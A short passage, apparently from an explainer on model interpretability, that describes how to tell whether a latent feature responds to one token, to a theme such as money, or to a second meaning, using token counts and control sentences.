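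An investigator can narrow this down without writing new texts by counting which tokens the latent fires on in each cluster. If one token accounts for most of the firings in every cluster, the investigator can then test the latent on a sentence that uses the token in an unrelated context, such as "The wizard refused the deal", and on a text about Brexit that leaves the token out. If the tokens vary but nearly all concern money, the latent probably responds to a theme, and each label describes only part of it. If the product and household clusters share their tokens while the Brexit cluster has its own, clustering may have found a real second meaning, which should be tested with its own set of sentences.
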